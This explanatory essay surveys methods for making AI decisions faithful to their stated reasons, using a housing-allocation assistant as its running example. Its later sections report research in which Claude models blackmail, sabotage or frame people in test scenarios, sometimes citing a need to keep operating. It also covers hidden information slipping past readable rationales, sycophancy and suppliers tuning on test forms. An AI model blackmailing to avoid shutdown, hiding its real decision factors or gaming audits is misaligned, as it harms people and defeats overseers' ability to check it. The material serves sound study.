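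The last condition, matching actions to descriptions, failed in Dargasz's own experiments. She trained an agent in a world with two bridges. A person always stood on the left bridge, and the agent learned to cross on the right one. She then moved the person to the right bridge. The agent still had its rule against pushing people, but the network that predicted pushes had learned the old layout and predicted no danger. In 1,000 runs the agent pushed the person off 438 times, and it never detected a conflict between its duties. Its list of reasons would have shown a duty not to push anyone, just as it did when the agent behaved well.

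The agent and its judge also understood the same duties differently. The judge took "don't push anyone" to mean staying off the bridge while somebody was on it, whereas the agent had learned to walk right up to a person and stop. The judge expected the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person. Corrections couldn't resolve this because the agent already had the rule the judge was citing, so it disregarded the corrections.

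GRACE's guard should catch such mismatches, but it can only check what it can define. It can easily check whether a phone number belongs to an emergency service, but checking whether the assistant, once connected, says enough to bring help is much harder. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings the guard's check will be probabilistic at best.

### Giving the rules to a language model

*Think Before You Act* (2026) argues instead that language models can read an organisation's policies as written and reason about them before acting, so nobody needs to translate them into logic. This would suit the council, whose housing policy is already in plain English. It would also avoid some translation mistakes, because a model might recognise that "missing letter" shouldn't cover a family whose landlord is in hospital.

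The drawback is that the model would then receive the priority order as an instruction, which it may not follow. *CORDA* (2026) tested this by telling models which moral norms took precedence. The best model's benchmark score averaged 0.924 across the different orderings, but some models failed to follow an order even when the prompt stated it explicitly. Models handled prohibitions on a single event well, such as causing direct personal harm. They were less consistent with norms that required a comparison, such as minimising the proportion of people harmed, and ranking families for emergency housing mostly involves comparisons.

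A rule engine can't skip a priority in this way. But a person or a model has to supply its facts, so a council that chose explicit rules would probably still use a language model to read the forms.

### Who may write the rules

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) recommends systems that can explain an overall verdict, such as "this action is permissible", by the reasons that contributed to it. GRACE can do this, for example by explaining that TherapAI had to consider a report because harm was foreseeable. The paper adds that explaining why a given fact counts as a reason at all requires a substantive moral theory. GRACE has no such theory, so if the patient's family asked why danger outranks privacy, it could reply only that its advisor had ranked them that way.

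The explanation is therefore only as good as the advisor. Jahn and colleagues allow the advisor to be a user, a human supervisor, an expert committee or a set of principles that the public has agreed on. Dargasz warns against letting just anyone impose their convictions on an agent, and against simply following public opinion, which may be just a prevailing mood. She recommends involving ethicists, but doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The council would also have to decide whether only its staff can propose corrections or whether applicants, who bear the consequences of the rules, can too.

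Requiring an advisor to state reasons offers some protection against bias. Suppose an official dislikes applications from one district and corrects the assistant whenever it offers a family there a room, giving missing documents as the reason. The assistant would learn a rule about missing documents and apply it in every district. The stated reason constrains later decisions, which Peters found separate explanation tools do not do. The protection fails if the official can cite a fact that is true mainly of families in the district she dislikes.

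Another way to handle moral disagreement is to build several moral views into the system. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe HERA, a project to give robots a number of philosophical principles for judging the same action. If a plan is acceptable under several of them, more people may accept it. If the principles disagree, the robot can signal that it is uncertain. TherapAI could similarly call a human therapist whenever its rules permit two conflicting actions.

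### Performance and evidence

Restricting an agent can make it worse at its job, or unable to do it. In the world with a person standing on the left bridge, Dargasz first trained the delivery network without the moral filter. It learned the shortest route, which led over that bridge. When she switched the filter on, the agent kept trying to enter the bridge and delivered none of its 1,000 packages. After training with the filter on, it used the other bridge and delivered them all. The moral and practical parts of such a system are therefore not fully independent, so a council that changed its rules might have to retrain the rest of its assistant.

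Giving moral duties strict priority also has a drawback. In another of Dargasz's worlds, a person needs help out of the water but isn't in danger of drowning, and the agent could deliver its package on the way by taking a slightly longer route. It still takes the direct route, as did the agent with the combined reward.

Separate modules make some repairs easier. When Dargasz moved the spot where people fell in, the agent with rules kept going to the old spot and rescued only 99 people in 396 runs in which somebody fell. Replacing its rescue network fixed this. The agent with the combined reward made only 61 rescues in 791 runs after the same change, and it needed a new reward calculation and complete retraining. That calculation also exceeded a two-hour limit on a nine-by-nine grid, where the agent with rules still made all its deliveries and rescued people in 568 of the 577 runs in which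 somebody fell in.

The logic may also scale poorly as rules are added. Baum and colleagues describe a procedure that checks every possible set of rules, and 20 rules make more than a million sets. A practical program could ignore rules that the facts don't trigger, but a long application form may trigger many at once.

All of these results come from simple grids with two moral rules, correct facts and an automated judge. There is less evidence for GRACE itself. Jahn and colleagues support it with the therapy example, and cite two programs that Dargasz released in January 2026 as proof that the approach is feasible. One applies GRACE to reinforcement learning and the other to language models, but the paper gives no results from either. The researchers are now building a full version and plan to measure how much the moral guidance reduces performance and adds computing time, how reliably agents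 follow the norms in new situations, and whether the system can learn from real human advisers and justify its behaviour well. In the conference version of the paper, they still list all of this as future work.

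## Making a trained model decide through its stated reasons

Somebody has to write and rank explicit rules such as GRACE's. A council that prefers to keep a model trained on past cases can try to make the model base its decisions on something officials can read, such as a few ratings, a passage from the application or a chain of thought. The council can also leave the model's structure unchanged and train it on moral reasons, hoping that the model will act on them.

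### Ratings between the form and the decision

A concept bottleneck model has a rating stage *g*, which predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a deciding stage *f*, which sees only those predictions:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

In the housing case, *x* is the application, *ĉ* might contain ratings for urgency, dependants and medical need, and *ŷ* is the applicant's place in the ranking. An official who spots a wrong rating can correct it, and the deciding stage then produces a new ranking.

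Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes how developers can train the two stages independently, one after the other, or together. Some later versions replace the single score for each concept with a list of numbers. Others add a side channel, which gives the deciding stage information that doesn't belong to any named concept. Side channels are meant to make up for concepts that nobody labelled, but they again let information reach the decision without passing through the stated factors.

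Information can get through even without a side channel. Suppose the rating stage scores urgency from 0 to 1, and the applicant's note shows the score to one decimal place. The refused mother and another applicant with one child both have five weeks left in their homes, and both notes show 0.2. The full scores are 0.18 for the mother and 0.22 for the other applicant, who lives in a favoured district. The deciding stage uses the full scores and ranks the other applicant higher. The decision depends only on the ratings, as intended, but the digits left out of the notes contain information about the postcode, a problem known as leakage.

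The council could prevent this by having the rating stage convert its scores to the displayed ratings, such as "urgent: yes" or "urgent: no", before passing anything to the deciding stage. To check whether an existing system leaks, an auditor could compare forms with the same displayed ratings but different postcodes. If their rankings differ, something other than the displayed ratings affects the decision. She could also train a probe, a simple separate model, to guess the postcode from the full scores and then from the displayed ratings.

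### What rounding the scores costs

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) uses probes on models that identify 200 bird species from photographs through 112 concepts, such as a curved beak. It compares a standard bottleneck with a concept embedding model, which stores a list of numbers for each concept. Some models learned from labels for each photograph, and others from one set of labels per species.

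| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe using full scores | Probe using yes-or-no scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, labels per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Standard, labels per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Embedding, labels per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Embedding, labels per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

With the standard model, yes-or-no scores lowered the probe's accuracy by 5.1 points in one case and about half a point in the other. A model that used yes-or-no concepts from the start might lose a different amount. The embedding model trained on labels for each photograph was 15 points more accurate than a probe that used its scores, because it also relied on internal numbers that the scores don't reflect.

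There could have been substantial leakage despite the half-point loss. When every photograph of a species has the same labels, a model can recognise the species first and then fill in that species' usual concepts, including ones that aren't visible. The pattern of yeses and noes still identifies the species. A housing model could likewise recognise a district from the postcode and answer "urgent: no" for most families there. Rounding the scores wouldn't help, because the postcode would have determined the displayed rating.

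Saralajew and colleagues found evidence of such shortcuts. They built a model that computes each concept score from one small patch of the photograph, so they could see which patch it used. With one set of concept labels per species, the patch was close to the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often scored body concepts from the head, which is a good clue to the species. In another test, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. The embedding model's concept score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which someone watching the scores would hardly notice, yet its answer about the species changed in 19.4% of cases.

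Closing these routes can reduce accuracy much more than rounding does. When the researchers restricted a model to small patches, a probe's accuracy fell from 72% to 43%. The best classifier that used people's labels for each photograph reached only 37.5%. Those labels contain mistakes and leave out fine detail, but the gap suggests that much of the usual accuracy comes from information the named concepts don't capture. Training both stages together raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered the concepts' accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. A council should therefore train the rating stage on urgency alone, before past housing decisions can influence what "urgent" means.

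### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is often necessary, because the list of concepts is seldom complete. A model that must recognise reptiles will do badly if nobody labelled scales, unless it gets information about scales some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to decide well when people have supplied the correct value of every concept. Corrections then still improve its answers, even though its internal representations contain more than the named concepts.

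This is a reasonable trade-off for identifying animals. But in the housing case, the information that makes up for a missing concept may be what the council has forbidden. If officials used to give rooms to people with serious illnesses and the model has no rating for medical need, it might use a district with many elderly residents as a substitute. The council would do better to look for the missing concept and add it.

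Researchers have also tried to measure leakage with a single score. One common definition says that a predicted concept leaks if it reveals more about the outcome than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses scores of this type and gives examples of models with similar accuracy that leak different amounts, so measuring accuracy can't replace testing for leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes predicting the outcome from only the least relevant concepts. If the model's values for those concepts predict the outcome better than the true values do, the model's values contain extra information about the outcome.

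However, a model can have a low leakage score even when its concepts play no part in its decisions. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard bottleneck scored 0.0523 and a variant called ECBM only 0.0017. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. An auditor has to check both that the ratings drive the decision and that they don't leak.

### Deciding from a selected passage

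The same approach works for text. One model selects a passage *r* from the application, and another decides from that passage alone:

$$r=\text{Select}(x),\qquad \hat y=\text{Decide}(r)$$

If the selected passage is "we have to leave on 14 May", the deciding model doesn't receive the postcode, and the applicant can read everything the model used.

The selector's choice of passage can still pass hidden information to the deciding model. Suppose a letter mentions the leaving date in its opening sentence and again at the end. If the two models are trained together on biased decisions, the selector could learn to pick the opening sentence for families from a favoured district and the closing one for everyone else, and the deciding model could learn to treat the two wordings differently. An auditor who read either passage would see a true statement about urgency.

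She can test for this by swapping the two sentences and checking whether the decision changes. The council can also reduce every passage to a standard form, such as the bare date. This corresponds to rounding a score, and it may lose something important, such as a remark that the landlord has already changed the locks.

The selector also leaves out text. It might pick the leaving date and omit a later sentence about a violent partner. The passage would be a faithful account of what the deciding model used, but it wouldn't explain why the other sentence was left out. Longer passages reduce this problem but are more likely to include a street name or a school.

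### Making a language model use its reasoning

A language model normally has both the form and its own reasoning in view when it writes a verdict. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, tried to make the answer depend on the reasoning alone, so that the question affects the answer only by affecting what the model writes first. They trained models on four sets of examples:

1. A question, sound reasoning and the correct answer.
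2. The same question, reasoning that leads to a different answer, and that answer.
3. The question with a misleading hint, such as an MIT professor's support for a wrong answer, followed by the original reasoning and the correct answer.
4. The original reasoning and answer without the question.

The second set rewards following the reasoning, and the other additions discourage relying on the question. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on their internal representations of earlier words. After training, CASE also blocks attention to the question while the model writes its answer, but leaves any answer options visible.

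The researchers tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on four sets of science, logic and common-sense questions. On a combined score for faithfulness, CASE beat the strongest competing method by 37% on average. Its average accuracy was 74.88%, compared with 74.80% for the strongest competitors. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on easy science questions separate the effect of the training from that of the block:

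| | Original model | Training only | Block only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92.2% | 94.6% | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Answers that changed when dots replaced the reasoning | 4.2% | 7.8% | 61.0% | 63.6% |
| Answers that changed when the question changed but the reasoning didn't | 35.8% | 23.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the block. That makes the second row less impressive than it looks, because a model that can see neither the question nor any reasoning has little basis for an answer, and blind guessing among four options would change about three-quarters of the answers. The third row is better evidence because it shows that the question had almost no influence once the reasoning was fixed.

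CASE did worse by this measure on true-or-false questions. The model has to see the statement it is judging, so the researchers blocked only 80% of the question. The share of answers that changed with the question rose from 38.2% to 48.0% for Llama and from 19.8% to 36.6% for Qwen3-8B, but fell for the third model. Even when the researchers hid the whole question from Llama, changing it altered 65% of the answers. Some of these changes may come from guessing, but a hidden question can still influence the answer.

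The reason is that the question is part of the model's input when it writes its reasoning. Its internal representation of each word in the reasoning can therefore hold information about the question, and the model can use all of those representations when it produces the answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. The housing assistant could write "urgency is low" for two families while its internal representations of those words differed by postcode. This is the same problem as the hidden digits in an urgency score.

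The council could remove this route by giving the written reasoning to a fresh copy of the model that has never seen the form. When the researchers tried a version of this on the easy science questions, accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 93.8%, but the combined faithfulness score dropped from 0.646 to 0.374, so they prefer the block. An auditor may reasonably choose the fresh copy because it guarantees that only readable text reaches the verdict. Neither method stops the postcode from influencing the written reasoning. The experiments also didn't include moral decisions.

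### Training for consistency

Instead of blocking a path, developers could reward a model when its decisions match its explanations. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a consistency term to a model's ordinary training objective:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathcal L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E[\phi]$$

The first term rewards good answers, and *θ* stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The function *φ* is 0 when a set of related answers is consistent and −1 when it isn't, and *λ* sets the weight given to consistency. To apply this to a chain of thought, developers change the factor given as decisive in the text, in the input, and check whether the model's new answer matches what its reasoning implies. If the housing assistant writes that it refused the mother because she has five weeks left, it should reach a different verdict when she has one day.

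The argument for this proposal is that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing the ideal answer. The main practical worry is that a model can be consistent in useless ways, such as by refusing everyone or giving explanations too vague to contradict. Pres and colleagues therefore want to combine consistency training with training that rewards helpful, specific answers. They also cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users.

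An inconsistent assistant can raise its consistency score either by starting to decide by urgency or by disclosing that it decides by postcode. Only the first gives the mother a fair decision, although the second would make an auditor's work much easier. The check covers only the factors that the explanation mentions. If urgency and postcode both affect the decision, the assistant can pass every test on urgency without mentioning the postcode. The council would have to add pairs of forms that differ only in postcode and require the same verdict for both.

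### Reasons written backwards from the answer

Training data can teach a model to rationalise. The council has years of decisions but few written reasons, so a developer might ask a language model to write reasoning that leads from each form to the official's decision, then train the assistant on that reasoning. If officials refused families because of their district, the language model would write a respectable argument about urgency for each refusal.

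Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied reasoning produced in this way. They used three measures of how much it depends on the known answer: how many of the answer's distinctive words it contains, how much easier each next word is to predict when the answer is visible, and how well the finished reasoning predicts the answer.

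Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the overlap in words, but it made the choice of each next word depend more on the answer, because a model has to keep taking the answer into account to avoid giving it away. The text also looked more like honest reasoning, so a reader would have found the problem harder to spot.

Peng and colleagues had more success with an outline. The model first lists its steps, each labelled by function, such as planning, retrieval or inference, and summarised without specific values, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". It then writes the full reasoning from the outline. This reduced all three kinds of dependence, and models trained on such reasoning scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on the text with concealed answers. The model can still see the answer throughout, so the method reduces rationalisation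 but doesn't rule it out.

CASE's second set of examples also uses reasoning written to reach a chosen answer, but CASE trains the model only on the answers in that set, so the model learns to follow such reasoning without learning to write it. The council could more simply have the language model reason about each old form without seeing the official's decision, then train on the cases where the model and the official agree. The disagreements would be worth an auditor's attention, since some of them may be refusals that no reason on the form can explain.

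### Teaching a model moral reasons

Anthropic tries to influence how its Claude models behave by training them on explanations of values. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how much such explanations help, using fictional situations in which a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

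| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar refusals with more explicit ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of those | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The model behaves well in all the examples in the second and third rows, so the way it explained itself seems to have mattered more than the behaviour alone. To produce the better explanations, the researchers added instructions about things like honesty and respect for rules, then removed them before training. The instructions may also have changed other features of the responses.

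The advice in the last row is the more striking result, because in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. The advice set was also about 28 times smaller than the largest set of refusals, and the model trained on it did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. It was crucial that Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

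In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. This training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits lasted through further training with rewards for harmless behaviour.

### Whether the taught reasons do any work

These comparisons show that reasons in the training data can improve a model's conduct, but not that the reasons the model later gives for a decision help produce that decision. A child whose parents explain why she mustn't hit people may learn not to hit as a habit, and repeat the explanation only when asked. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of well-justified refusals could learn to produce both refusals and justifications without the refusals depending on the justifications. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation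 addressed to the user, and they left the model's separate chain of thought switched off in these training sets.

After the advice training, the model wrote at length that blackmail is manipulative and a betrayal of basic ethics. Before the training, models that chose blackmail often cited the need to keep operating, but Macar and colleagues found that deleting such remarks barely changed the decision to blackmail. The new remarks about ethics need the same test before anyone can say they stop the model from blackmailing. The experiments on moral deliberation suggest that such reasoning can affect a choice, but the effect varied between models and statements.

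Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closer to intervening on the reasons. They trained models on documents about different specifications of good behaviour, then gave them identical further training. The models could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had learned about. The stated values therefore influenced the models' general tendencies, but this does not show that those values operate in each decision.

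OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. A model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did about as well in realistic tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The effects of the documents about bad behavior tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The benefits Anthropic found may have lasted because its later training rewarded the same good conduct, which training on reasoning problems isn't designed to do. The two companies also used different models and documents.

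Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the success of the advice training, because one successful transfer between two very different situations doesn't guarantee another. The council would therefore need evidence from housing decisions rather than blackmail tests.

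Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model needs written reasoning less, that reasoning is less likely to determine its answer, unless something makes the answer depend on it.

### Guarantees, costs and failures

| Design | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
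| Concept bottleneck with rounded ratings | The decision depends only on ratings that people can read | Labels for every concept, and accuracy if the list is incomplete | The postcode influences the ratings |
| Written reasoning with the form blocked | The verdict can't draw on the blocked text directly | Access to the model's weights, retraining, and about 45% more time per question in one test | The postcode influences the text or its internal representation |
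| Training on moral reasons | Nothing about any single decision | Good training data and retraining | Conduct improves only in familiar situations, or the stated reasons have no effect |

The council can combine these designs. A language model could read the letters and rate urgency, dependants and medical need on a short scale, and an ordinary formula could turn the ratings into a ranking. A leaving date needs no learned rating, because a program can count the days. The language model would then make only the judgements that require reading, such as whether a family's present home is unsafe, and the auditor could focus her tests on those.

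### An acceptance test

Before the council accepts any such system, it can require the supplier to pass three tests on realistic forms.

1. **Change a stated factor.** Take applicants whom the assistant refused for low urgency and move their leaving dates to tomorrow. Their urgency ratings should rise, and so should their places in the ranking. Then restore the form and change only the rating, or have the model write a version of its reasoning that says "high urgency". The ranking should change again.
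2. **Hold the stated factors fixed and change a forbidden one.** Change the postcode and any details that reveal it, such as the school. The ratings should stay the same. Then lock the displayed ratings or the written reasoning and change the postcode again. The ranking should stay the same too. If the ratings move, the postcode is acting through the stated reasons. If only the ranking moves, it is going around them or hiding in digits that nobody sees.
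3. **Reverse a priority.** Suppose the council puts urgency before dependants. One family has to leave tomorrow with one child, and another has three weeks left and four children. The first should rank higher, and the order should switch when the council puts dependants first. A family that is ahead on both counts should stay ahead under either policy.

The third test detects a system that agrees with the council's policy only because old decisions happened to follow it. The council can reverse the priority in a bottleneck by changing the formula in the deciding stage, or in a language model by changing the written policy. A model that has learned its priorities from training may not respond to the new policy, and the supplier would then have to retrain it whenever the council revised its policy.

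The auditor should choose many forms close to the cutoff, where a small influence can decide who gets a room. She should also decide in advance how many failures she will accept. If the postcode changes none of 300 randomly chosen decisions, she can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than about 1% of similar ones. In a council with 2,000 applications a year, it could still change the decision for up to about 20 families. With a language model, she also needs to run each version several times.

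She should not show the supplier the test forms. When Anthropic trained a model on situations like those in its own test, the model's score improved but its results on separate audits did not. A supplier that tunes its assistant on the council's forms could, without meaning to cheat, raise its test score in the same way.
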